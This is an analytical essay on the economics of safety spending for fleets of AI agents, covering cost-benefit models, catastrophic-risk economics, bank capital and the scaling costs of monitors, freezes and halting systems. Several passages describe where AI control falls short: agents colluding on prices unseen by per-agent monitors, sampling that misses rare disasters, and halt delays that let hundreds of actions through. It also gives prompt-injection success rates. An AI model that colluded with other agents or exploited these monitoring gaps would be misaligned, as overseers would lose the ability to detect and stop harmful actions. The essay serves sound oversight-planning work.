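The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, that no amount of money removes the risk completely, and that there are no fixed costs. They also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome.

In one of their examples, the chance of a successful attack falls as v ÷ (αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is. The best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, is then:

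z ÷ vL = (√x − 1) ÷ x, where x = αvL

This share is highest at x = 4, where it equals one quarter. For instance, if L is $400,000, every attack would succeed without protection, and spending $100,000 halves the chance of success, the firm should spend exactly $100,000. If only half of attacks would succeed without protection, it should spend about $41,000, or 21 percent of the $200,000 expected loss.

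Raising the denominator to a power β of 1 or more changes the maximum share to (β ÷ (β + 1))^(β+1). This is 25 percent when β is 1 and approaches 1/e, or 36.8 percent, as β grows. Gordon and Loeb proved the same 1/e ceiling for a second family of functions. The best amount is often much lower than this ceiling.

The company with 1,000 agents can use the rule as a rough test. A monitor that adds 20 percent to its $10,000 daily computing bill costs $730,000 a year. That is within 37 percent of the expected loss only if the threat would cost the company an average of about $2 million a year or more. If people also spend $10,000 a day reviewing false alarms, the expected loss would have to be at least about $12 million a year.

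In the second family, protection becomes very expensive when a system is extremely vulnerable. With the same values of L and α, the firm should spend only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, a little protection achieves almost nothing. An operator whose agent falls for nearly every attack might do better to keep valuable data away from it.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every function that meets their assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He considered threats that a firm can remove completely by spending an amount b, with the chance of success falling as:

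S = v × (1 − z ÷ b)^k

The highest share is then ((k − 1) ÷ k)^(k−1), which approaches 50 percent as k falls towards 2. At that limit, the firm spends half of the expected loss and removes three-quarters of it. Willemson showed that a slight change makes the function meet all of the original assumptions without changing the result. If he also dropped a smoothness condition, the share could come arbitrarily close to 100 percent. However, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that other researchers have extended the 37 percent rule to a wider class of functions.

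No percentage ceiling on security spending holds in general. If a $90 defence removes an expected loss of $100 and no cheaper version exists, the firm should buy it. Many safety mechanisms for agents are similarly all-or-nothing, because half of a monitor may be useless. The 37 percent rule is therefore a reasonable first guess where spending can rise gradually, but an operator shouldn't reject a mechanism only because it costs more than the rule allows.

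### When users refuse

A firm can decide its own budget, but many defences also take up the time of people who had no say in them. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice act rationally. The advice protects them from direct losses that are generally small, but following it takes effort worth much more than those losses. He found that the amount of advice keeps growing while its benefit is "largely speculative or moot."

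Suppose a household's buying agent asks for confirmation once a day, and checking each purchase takes one minute. At $20 an hour, the checks cost about $122 a year. If they would prevent a $500 fraud that otherwise hits one household in 50 each year, they save an average of $10 a year. A household that approves everything unread is therefore making a sensible choice, but the confirmation then provides no protection. The operator's measurements wouldn't show whether the household reads the requests, since the agent waits for a click either way.

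The calculation changes if the agent's mistakes also hurt other people. If each fraud did $10,000 of damage elsewhere in the market, the daily check would prevent $200 of harm to others per household and would be worth doing, but the household would still have no reason to do it. An adoption threshold also ignores this harm, because it depends on what users will tolerate rather than on what outsiders lose.

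### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Security engineers often know how common an attack is. Google could justify its choice of defence partly because the kind of error it prevents accounted for 40 percent of the memory-safety attacks its researchers had recorded over a decade. There is no comparable record of attacks on agents. Tests of prompt injection measure how often an attack succeeds (v in the Gordon-Loeb model), but they can't measure how likely an attack is (t), because the researchers launch the attacks themselves.

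An operator can't set a sensible security budget without knowing roughly how often tasks meet attacks. Assuming CaMeL and DRIFT faced the same 13,935 attacks in the *CapLite* tests, CaMeL let through 0.14 percent and DRIFT 1.54 percent. CaMeL also used 65,600 more tokens per task, which cost about 13 cents at $2 per million. If one task in 100 meets an attack, and leaving aside the difference in completed tasks, CaMeL is worth the extra money when a successful attack costs more than about $940. If only one task in 100,000 meets an attack, that threshold rises to about $940,000.

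Attackers also respond to defences. Szekeres and colleagues report that a low-overhead, widely adopted protection against one type of attack led attackers to switch to another, and they concluded that attackers could defeat every protection then in use. Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out this response because it holds the probability of an attack fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) lets the attacker choose how much to invest too, and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than in the original model. A probe or rule that adds almost no overhead in its first year may therefore need frequent replacement, which steady-state overhead doesn't include.

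Accidents are easier to budget for than attacks. A coding agent that deletes the wrong file by mistake isn't looking for the weakest defence, so its past error rate is a fair guide to the next month as long as the model and the tasks stay the same. For common mistakes, an operator can measure a check's overhead, count the errors it finds, and compare the two, as Google did with its library.

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model because they considered it unrealistic to treat a firm as risk-neutral when a single loss could be immense. They wrote that a more cautious firm should spend more. How much more depends on how strongly the firm wants to avoid such a loss, and their model does not address that.

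## The view that safety pays off only in rare disasters

Gordon and Loeb left catastrophic losses out of their model, but some economists consider those losses the main reason to pay for safety. On this view, a monitor or a freeze is like fire insurance. It costs money almost every year, and its owner should judge it by what it would save in the rare year when something goes badly wrong.

### The break-even calculation

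A mechanism that makes a disaster less likely is worth having, on average, if:

yearly cost < fall in the yearly probability of disaster × loss in a disaster

If a safety mechanism costs $5 million a year and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $1 billion, then to break even it has to lower the yearly probability of that disaster by at least 0.5 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

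Such a mechanism would usually look like waste. By lowering the yearly risk of disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it raises the chance of a decade without one from about 90 percent to about 95 percent. It therefore changes the outcome in about one decade in 20, and in the other 19 the owner spends $50 million and gets nothing back.

For the company with 1,000 agents, the monitor that costs $730,000 a year has to lower the yearly risk of a $1 billion loss by only 0.07 percentage points to break even. Reviewing its false alarms raises the yearly cost to about $4.4 million and the required reduction to 0.44 points. False alarms therefore matter on this view too, because they make the required reduction six times as large.

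If the yearly probability of the $1 billion loss is 0.3 percent, even a mechanism that eliminates this risk is worth only $3 million a year. Its value also depends on whose losses are counted. The owners of a company worth $100 million can lose no more than that, and the other $900 million of damage is an externality, so they would want the yearly probability to fall by 5 percentage points before paying $5 million.

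### What risk aversion adds

The break-even formula treats a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $10 million. Many people would pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin, because a dollar matters more to them when they have few left. Economists often describe this attitude with a utility function, which gives the value a person places on having wealth c:

u(c) = c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or ln c when γ = 1

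The number γ measures risk aversion and is zero for a risk-neutral person. Suppose an owner has a 1 percent chance of losing 90 percent of their wealth. A risk-neutral owner would pay up to 0.9 percent of it to remove the risk. An owner with logarithmic utility would pay up to the share x at which paying for certain is as good as taking the chance:

ln(1 − x) = 0.99 × ln 1 + 0.01 × ln 0.1

This gives 2.3 percent. The table shows the most that different owners would pay to remove a 1 percent chance of various losses, as a share of their wealth.

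| Share of wealth at risk | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.69% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 0.90% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 4.5% | 50% | 90% |

Risk aversion hardly matters for a loss the owner can easily survive. A company worth $100 billion that might lose $1 billion can use the simple formula. When the owner could lose almost everything, the answer depends mostly on γ, which nobody can measure precisely.

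### When the average loss has no limit

These calculations assume that the size of the disaster is known. Suppose instead that a company has a 10 percent chance each year of losing $1 million, and smaller chances of losing $10 million, $100 million and so on. If each loss is 100 times rarer than the one before, the first three add $100,000, $10,000 and $1,000 to the average yearly loss, and the total settles at about $111,000. If each is ten times rarer, each one adds $100,000 and the total grows without limit.

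Both examples have fat tails, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome becomes more extreme. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that uncertainty about catastrophes naturally leads to fat tails, which can make the expected loss unbounded. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

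Weitzman asked how much people would give up today for a guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the distant future. If consumption growth follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation s, the answer is finite and contains the factor e^(γ²s²/2). But people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, and however many they have, the probability they should give to very large values of s falls only as a power of s. The exponential factor grows faster than any power shrinks, so the answer, averaged over all possible values of s, is infinite.

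Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing catastrophes. To get a finite answer, he put a very large but limited value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on saving a life, and the result depends heavily on that value. His climate figures were admittedly crude, with a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman, 2011).

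Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He had set out two of these conditions in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*.

The first is that the harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought this unrealistic because it implies that the world would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

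The second is that the tail must be fat enough for the level of risk aversion, γ. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c^a. The expected loss of utility is then infinite only if γ is at least a + 1. Nordhaus estimated that a was about 4.2, using declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. γ would therefore have to be above 5, which is higher than economists normally observe.

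The evidence is weaker for the worst cases. For declines of more than 70 percent, his estimate of a was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. The record also contains no global collapse. It suggests the dismal theorem is unlikely to apply but can't rule it out. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) supports a middle position. It put fat-tailed distributions into a climate model and found that the results depended strongly on the tails, but that how much people valued the future could still matter.

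Nordhaus also described a practical test. A city planning for earthquakes can calculate how far from a fault to allow building if it considers only earthquakes that happen at least once in 100 years, then repeat the calculation for once in 1,000 years, and so on. If the safe distance stops changing, the rarest earthquakes don't affect the decision. An operator of agents could test a monitoring budget in the same way. If the best budget keeps rising as the operator includes rarer disasters, it depends mainly on where the operator sets the cutoff.

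### How much to spend against extinction

Some economists have applied this kind of reasoning to the risk that AI causes human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a person's 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person.

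In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years. Extinction then either happens or doesn't, and the survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. If X is total safety spending, measured in years of GDP, the risk is:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × (1 − ξ)^X

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one full year's GDP would remove. The baseline sets δ₀ at 1 percent, φ and ξ at one half, and γ at 2, and it gives no weight to future generations.

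| Assumptions | Best spending per year, according to Jones | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Extinction risk comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

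Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. In a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, generally because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

The baseline result fails a simple check, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, and Jones values the life at stake at about 120 years of GDP per person, so the benefit is only about 0.4 years of GDP. The likely cause is that the model counts ten years of spending in calculating the fall in risk but only one year of lost consumption in calculating the cost.

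If the calculation includes all ten years of lost consumption, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Of the cases in the table, only the one with a future generation would still justify spending, at about 2.7 percent of GDP a year.

Other plausible assumptions do justify spending. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With an initial risk of 5 percent, the corrected calculation gives spending of about 8 percent of GDP a year. With a risk of 1 percent, it gives about 2 percent if removing half of the removable risk would take a tenth of a year's GDP rather than a full year's. A tenth may well be closer to the truth, since a full year's GDP is an enormous sum, but nobody has measured how much the spending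 would reduce the risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that even with a risk of about 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. Their comparison assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, so the figure is an upper limit on what safety is worth, not an estimate of what any real measure would achieve.

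Safety can also lead to deaths if it delays useful technology. In slides on whether to develop AI, Jones (2025) reports that people with logarithmic utility would accept a one-time extinction risk of 33 percent for much faster growth. More risk-averse people, with a γ of 2 or 3, would accept 2 percent or less. But if AI also halved death rates, for instance by curing cancer, even people with a γ of 3 would accept about 25 percent.

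All these figures are for a whole society's response to AI. An operator can't use them to work out what one monitor is worth, because that depends on how much of the risk the monitor removes.

### Bank capital, the best-measured case

Bank regulation offers a comparison with far better data, because many countries have had banking crises. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. Rules that require more capital make loans slightly more expensive in every year, but make crises less likely.

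The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, estimated both the losses from banking crises and the output lost to higher capital requirements in its *Assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010). A typical country had a crisis every 20 to 25 years. The total loss from a crisis was 19 percent of a year's output if the economy eventually recovered in full, and 63 percent in the median of all comparable studies. Raising the ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets by one percentage point reduced annual output by about 0.09 percent.

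These estimates fit directly into the break-even formula. In the table, the benefits and the cost are shares of yearly output.

| Increase in capital | Fall in yearly crisis probability | Benefit if a crisis costs 19% | Benefit if a crisis costs 63% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 7% to 8% | 1.6 points | 0.30% | 1.01% | 0.09% |
| From 9% to 10% | 0.5 points | 0.10% | 0.32% | 0.09% |
| From 10% to 11% | 0.4 points | 0.08% | 0.25% | 0.09% |
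| From 12% to 13% | 0.2 points | 0.04% | 0.13% | 0.09% |
| From 13% to 14% | 0.1 points | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

The first extra percentage point is worth 3 to 11 times its cost, but each further point helps less. Banks should stop at about 10 percent if crises cause only temporary losses, and at about 13 percent if the higher estimate is right. The Basel Committee left out any premium for risk aversion and assumed that banks pass all their extra costs on to borrowers, so the true benefit may be larger relative to the cost. It also warned that earlier studies may have blamed crises for losses with other causes, which would make the benefit smaller.

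Later estimates of the best level of bank capital vary. In *The costs and benefits of bank capital* (2019), the Basel Committee reviewed eight further studies and concluded that the best level was probably similar to its first estimate or higher. The studies' estimates ranged from about 10 to 25 percent, partly because they define capital differently. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (December 2025), the Bank of England reported that it had lowered its benchmark from 14 to 13 percent, which it placed towards the lower end of the range likely to be best for growth.

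The 2019 review also describes a study of 17 countries between 1870 and 2013, which found that countries whose banks had more capital were about as likely as others to have a crisis but lost much less output when one came. Similarly, a freeze may stop a disaster from spreading even if it can't prevent one. If the yearly risk stays at 1 percent and the freeze cuts the loss from $1 billion to $500 million, it is worth $5 million a year, the same as halving the risk.

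Even with dozens of crises to study, researchers' estimates of the best amount of protection differ by more than a factor of two. Operators of AI agents have a much shorter record of failures to learn from.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Critics object that this reasoning can justify any expense. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a $5 million mechanism has to lower the yearly risk by only 0.0005 percentage points, or 1 in 200,000, to break even. No test could show whether a mechanism does that, so people can justify a larger safety budget by assuming a larger disaster.

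Weitzman argues that, other things being equal, a cautious person should take extreme risks more seriously when estimates of their probability are vaguer. This is a good reason to value protection highly, but it isn't evidence that a particular monitor provides any.

Simple arithmetic can expose some invented numbers. If a company justifies ten mechanisms by claiming that each lowers the yearly risk of disaster by 0.5 percentage points, it implies that its risk without them is at least 5 percent. If 1,000 similar companies each claim a 1 percent yearly risk of a $1 billion disaster, there should be about ten such disasters a year. Investigators can compare that prediction with the record, even though no single company could test its own estimate.

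An operator can also avoid choosing one probability by asking whether the required fall in risk is believable. If every reasonable estimate of the fall is above 0.5 points, the $5 million mechanism is worth buying. If the estimates range from 0.01 to 2 points, the calculation is inconclusive, and the operator would do better to look for a cheaper mechanism or more evidence.

### Safeguards that fail in a disaster or cause one

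A mechanism may fail during the disaster it is meant to stop. If the yearly risk is 1 percent and the mechanism has a 50 percent chance of stopping the disaster, it lowers the risk by the required 0.5 points. If that chance is only 20 percent, the mechanism is worth $2 million a year instead of $5 million. Its everyday record is a poor guide to that chance. A team might cope well with reviewing 1,000 false alarms a day but have no time to find the alerts that matter when thousands of agents fail at once.

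Bank capital buffers have a similar problem. Regulators require banks to hold them for use in a crisis, but the Bank of England reports that banks are reluctant to use them. During the Covid pandemic, the Bank supported lending by cutting one buffer, while banks were less willing to use the buffers that regulators had not cut. A freeze could also go unused if somebody has to decide to use it. In a related argument about asteroids, Nordhaus says that if no policy could prevent the worst impacts, they shouldn't affect the choice of policy, however terrible they would be.

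A safeguard can also cause a disaster. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from attacks, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. Parametrix, which insures businesses against computer outages, estimated that it cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses.

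The break-even formula should therefore use the net fall in risk. If a mechanism lowers the yearly probability of a $1 billion loss by 0.6 percentage points but adds a 0.2 percent chance of an equally expensive failure, the net fall is 0.4 points. That is worth $4 million a year, less than the mechanism's $5 million cost. A system-wide freeze for agents can add risk in this way, because one badly chosen threshold could halt all of them at once.

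Introducing changes gradually makes such failures smaller. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of those computers first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. But the other 99 percent would have been protected later, which matters if an attack is already spreading. The outage alone doesn't prove that the software was a bad purchase, because that also depends on how much damage it has prevented, which is much harder to measure than the number of computers that crashed.

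### Mechanisms that also pay on ordinary days

Some safety mechanisms are worth running even if no disaster ever occurs. Google's hardened C++ library, for example, prevents many ordinary crashes. Monitors for agents could also be worth running just for the ordinary mistakes they catch.

At the company with 1,000 agents, the monitor uses $2,000 of computing power a day. If it catches all 100 of the day's harmful actions and saves an average of $20 on each, it covers that cost, and any protection against disasters is free. To cover the review of false alarms as well, it has to save an average of $120 on each. If catching ordinary mistakes covers only part of the cost, the break-even formula applies to the rest. For example, if it saves $4 million of the $4.4 million yearly cost, the monitor has to lower the yearly probability of a $1 billion loss by only 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.44.

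Other mechanisms are useful only in a disaster. One is the system-wide pause that Tomašev and colleagues propose as a last resort, which costs little while it is idle. If maintaining it costs $50,000 a year, it pays for itself by lowering the yearly probability of a $1 billion loss by 0.005 percentage points. Its owner would still need to rehearse the pause occasionally to check that it works. An hour-long rehearsal with all 1,000 agents would use 1,000 agent-hours, as much as the company loses to wrongful freezes in two days.

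## Does the cost grow faster than the number of agents?

The company in these examples has 1,000 agents, and its monitor uses $2,000 of computing power a day. If the company grew to 10,000 agents, the monitor might cost $20,000 a day, which would still be 20 percent of the computing bill. It might cost many times that if it has to follow how the agents affect one another as well as what each one does.

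The four views start to differ on this question. Engineers who expect the cost of safety to become negligible usually assume that checking the thousandth agent costs about as much as checking the first. If each extra agent costs more to check than the one before, safety will eventually cost more than the work itself as the system grows, however cheap a single check becomes. People who regard most checks as waste would then have a stronger case in large systems than in small ones.

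### Agents, pairs and samples

The cost of a monitor that reads each agent's work separately grows in step with the number of agents. Some problems, however, are visible only when a monitor looks at two agents together. Two sellers' agents might keep electricity prices high by matching each other's increases, although each one's behaviour looks normal. A monitor that searches for this has to compare every agent with every other. With n agents, the number of comparisons is:

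pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Each agent has n − 1 possible partners, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice.

| Agents | Pairs | Pairs per agent | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4.5 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 49.5 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 499.5 | about 166 million |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | about 5,000 | about 167 billion |

If comparing two agents cost one cent a day, as much as a single action, ten agents would need 45 cents of comparisons on a computing bill of $100. The company with 1,000 agents would pay about $5,000 for comparisons on a bill of $10,000, and at 10,000 agents it would pay about $500,000 on a bill of $100,000. Above about 400 agents, the comparisons would cost more than the ordinary 20 percent monitor. If engineers made each comparison 100 times cheaper, that threshold would rise to about 40,000 agents. Better engineering can therefore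 keep pairwise monitoring affordable only up to a certain number of agents.

Most pairs of agents don't affect each other, though. If each of the 1,000 agents works with six others, there are only 3,000 working pairs, and that number grows in proportion to the number of agents. To limit monitoring to those pairs safely, the operator must know which they are. A monitor that identifies pairs by tracking messages would miss the households' buying agents, which affect one another only through electricity prices.

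Totals and samples take even less computation. The warning signs that Tomašev and colleagues propose to track, such as the number of transactions or one group's share of the resources, are sums. Software can update a sum once per transaction, with almost no computation and without comparing agents.

If an auditor checks only a random sample of actions, the cost may not grow at all. When about 2 percent of actions break some rule, checking 750 of them is enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point, 19 times out of 20, whether the agents took a million actions or a billion. But if one of those actions is disastrous, the sample has a 0.075 percent chance of including it among a million and a 0.000075 percent chance among a billion. Sampling is therefore useful for measuring how the system usually behaves, but it is almost no help to those who pay for safety because of rare disasters.

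It may not be enough for an operator to watch each agent separately and ignore the pairs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. Agents that are easy to monitor one at a time may be hard to monitor together, and a group may have dangerous abilities that no member has. The foundation expects that many current monitoring methods won't extend to groups without further work.

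The possible loss from a mistake may also grow faster than the number of agents, because a mistake has more places to spread in a larger group. If the cost of safety mechanisms and the possible loss grow at the same rate, the break-even calculation gives the same result for a group of any size. Faster growth in cost is therefore not by itself a reason for going without safety mechanisms.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

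OpenAI runs one of the largest monitoring systems that any company has described. It is a cascade that starts with probes on every token the model produces. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists three more automated layers above the probes: a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond after that. In August 2026, the company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored, which is close to the 25 percent or so that Anthropic gives for using a small model to filter a larger one's traffic.

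The probes' work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and the work of the later layers depends on how many alerts they receive. If the share of activity that triggers an alert stays the same, ten times as many agents will need ten times as much monitoring, and the overhead will remain at 20 percent.

The cost of investigations could grow faster than the number of agents. OpenAI says its investigators examine an agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity. For a team, someone also has to decide whose activity to include. The company with 1,000 agents has about 1,000 false alarms a day. If investigating each one means reading the flagged agent's 1,000 actions for that day, the total is a million actions. If it means reading the whole team's record, the total is a billion. With 10,000 agents, there would be ten times as many alarms and the team's record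 would be ten times as long, so that total would be a hundred times larger. Limiting each investigation to the flagged agent and the six it works with would keep the reading proportional to the number of agents, but could miss a cause elsewhere in the team.

OpenAI's total cost also depends on how much it chooses to monitor, which can change even if the number of agents doesn't. The company used to focus its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as frontier training runs. Since August it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the level of its model Sol. For Astra, which was unreleased at the time, it extended the requirement to every use with tools.

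According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose what share of its computing power the monitoring covers, so outsiders can't work out how much it adds to the company's total bill. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

The 20 percent figure is weak evidence about whether the cost grows faster than the number of agents. OpenAI adds that the cost varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The average could be 20 percent because monitoring adds 20 percent to the cost of every workload, or because it adds 5 percent for small jobs and 50 percent for large teams of agents. OpenAI would have to report the overhead separately for teams of different sizes to show which is true.

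### Stopping many agents at once

Detecting a problem is of little use if the operator can't stop the agents quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can halt a job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, the software that runs the model checks whether a job still has permission each time the job requests more output. Each request needs at most one check, so the number of checks grows in step with the traffic, and a single check takes very little work. The 35-second delay in halting a job comes from a cache, a store of recent answers that reduces the number of lookups. If the software kept each answer for 30 seconds, for example, a job that made one request a second would need one lookup instead of 30. OpenAI is trying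 to make halts immediate, which will probably take either more lookups or a way to cancel stored permissions.

A delay of 35 seconds matters more in a large system. At the company with 1,000 agents, each agent acts about once every 86 seconds, so most would not act again before a halt took effect, but the agents together would still take about 400 actions. At the same rate, 10,000 agents would take about 4,000.

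Control Room is also designed to fail closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. Letting the jobs continue would avoid losing work, but there would be no way to stop them.

If the company used a similar system that was out of service 0.1 percent of the time, it would lose 8,760 agent-hours a year, about 5 percent of what it loses to wrongful freezes. The loss per agent doesn't depend on the size of the system, but an outage stops every agent at once, so a customer waiting for urgent work can't turn to another agent.

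### A thousand agents on one proof

Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) provides a better test of scale. It describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet. Commands and file changes had to pass a classifier before they took effect, and a second, offline monitor reviewed everything the team did.

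Dozens of agents had produced such a proof in September, using about 6 billion output tokens over 11 days. The larger team used about 2 billion, so a monitor that reads every output token would have had a third as much to read, even though there were many more agents. Adding agents raises the running cost of this kind of monitor only if it increases the total amount of text they produce.

The saving can't be credited to the size of the team, because the two runs differed in other ways. The November agents used a newer model, started with 47 proved lemmas (intermediate results) from the September work, and had no human researcher directing them. Still, the comparison shows why an operator should divide the cost of safety by the work done rather than by the number of agents. The cost of reading the output fell by two-thirds per unit of work, but it fell far more per agent because the same bill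 was spread over many more agents.

The classifier's delay also need not grow with the number of agents, because the checks can run in parallel if there are enough machines. If each check took 0.6 seconds and each agent acted once every 86 seconds, the checks would lengthen a 28.7-hour run by about 12 minutes, whether there were ten agents or 1,000.

A large team may even need fewer of those machines per agent. If agents act at that pace but at random moments, and the operator wants fewer than 5 percent of their commands to wait for a free machine, then Erlang C, the standard formula for a queue with several servers, gives 3 machines for 100 agents and 13 for 1,000. Ten times as many agents need only a little over four times as many machines, because bursts of activity from different agents tend to even out. The saving disappears if the agents all act at once, for instance when the lead agent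 gives every worker a task at the same moment.

Some of the team's equipment served both safety and ordinary operation. Martin reports that a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out, so each of the 1,000 agents had its own lightweight virtual machine. This also isolated the agents from one another, but a team of that size would have needed separate machines even without safety rules, so only the extra cost of isolating them belongs in the steady-state overhead.

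One lead agent directed 999 helpers, so the team had 999 direct links instead of the 499,500 needed to connect every pair of agents. The agents shared notes through a database and code through a common store, and all of these requests passed through a single gateway. A check there would see each request once, so its cost would grow with the traffic. This layout reduces the number of messages to check, but any agent could still read any other agent's notes. Checking each note once doesn't reveal a problem that only shows up when notes from many agents are read together.

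### The cost of coordination

Teams of agents are expensive even without safety mechanisms, because they use tokens to divide up the work, write to one another and repair conflicting changes. The correct baseline for a monitored team is the same team without the monitor. An operator who compares the monitored team with an unmonitored single agent will count all of that coordination as a cost of safety.

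In a 2025 account of its multi-agent research tool, Anthropic reported that agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The multi-agent systems therefore used a little under four times as many tokens as a single agent.

Whether the extra tokens are worthwhile depends on the task. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that a team with a central coordinator did about 80 percent better than a single agent on financial problems that could be split into parallel parts. On tasks whose steps had to be done in order, every kind of team they tested did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

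Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers the explanation that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

In one of the study's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, a task that splits easily. They shared their findings on a forum and sent them to a separate agent that judged whether each flaw was real and new. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of the study, gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview. The coordinated group found 266 flaws and used about 27 million output tokens, while agents working independently found 21 and used about 6.5 million.

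That is about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the coordinated group and 310,000 for the independent agents, but the groups had not searched the same code. About half of the coordinated group's flaws lay outside the core directories that the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw, so communication did not add to the cost of finding each one. It also led the agents to search code that nobody had told them to search. When the researchers moved on to tasks that depended on one another, coordination became costly, and adding agents no longer reliably made the group more efficient.

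Coordination also raises the cost of monitoring, even when the monitor's overhead is a fixed percentage. If a single agent needs a million tokens for a job and a team needs four million, a monitor with 20 percent overhead uses the equivalent of 200,000 tokens for the single agent and 800,000 for the team. Comparing runs with the monitor on and off would give 20 percent in both cases. An operator deciding between a single agent and a team should count the fourfold increase as part of the team's cost.

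### When one freeze stops the whole team

As the number of agents grows, the cost of freezes can rise much faster than the cost of monitors. At the company with 1,000 agents, each agent is wrongly frozen for 30 minutes once per 24 hours of work. If the other agents keep working during a freeze, the total working time lost grows in proportion to the number of agents. If the whole team has to wait, a larger team has more freezes and more agents waiting during each one, so the loss grows with the square of the team's size.

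| Agents | Wrongful freezes per 24 hours of work | Agent-hours lost if the others carry on | Agent-hours lost if everyone waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 |

A team of ten that always waits would lose 5 hours for every 24 it worked, which some operators might accept. A team of 100 would lose 50 hours and spend most of its time idle. The table assumes that freezes never overlap, which is true if an agent can't trigger one while it is waiting.

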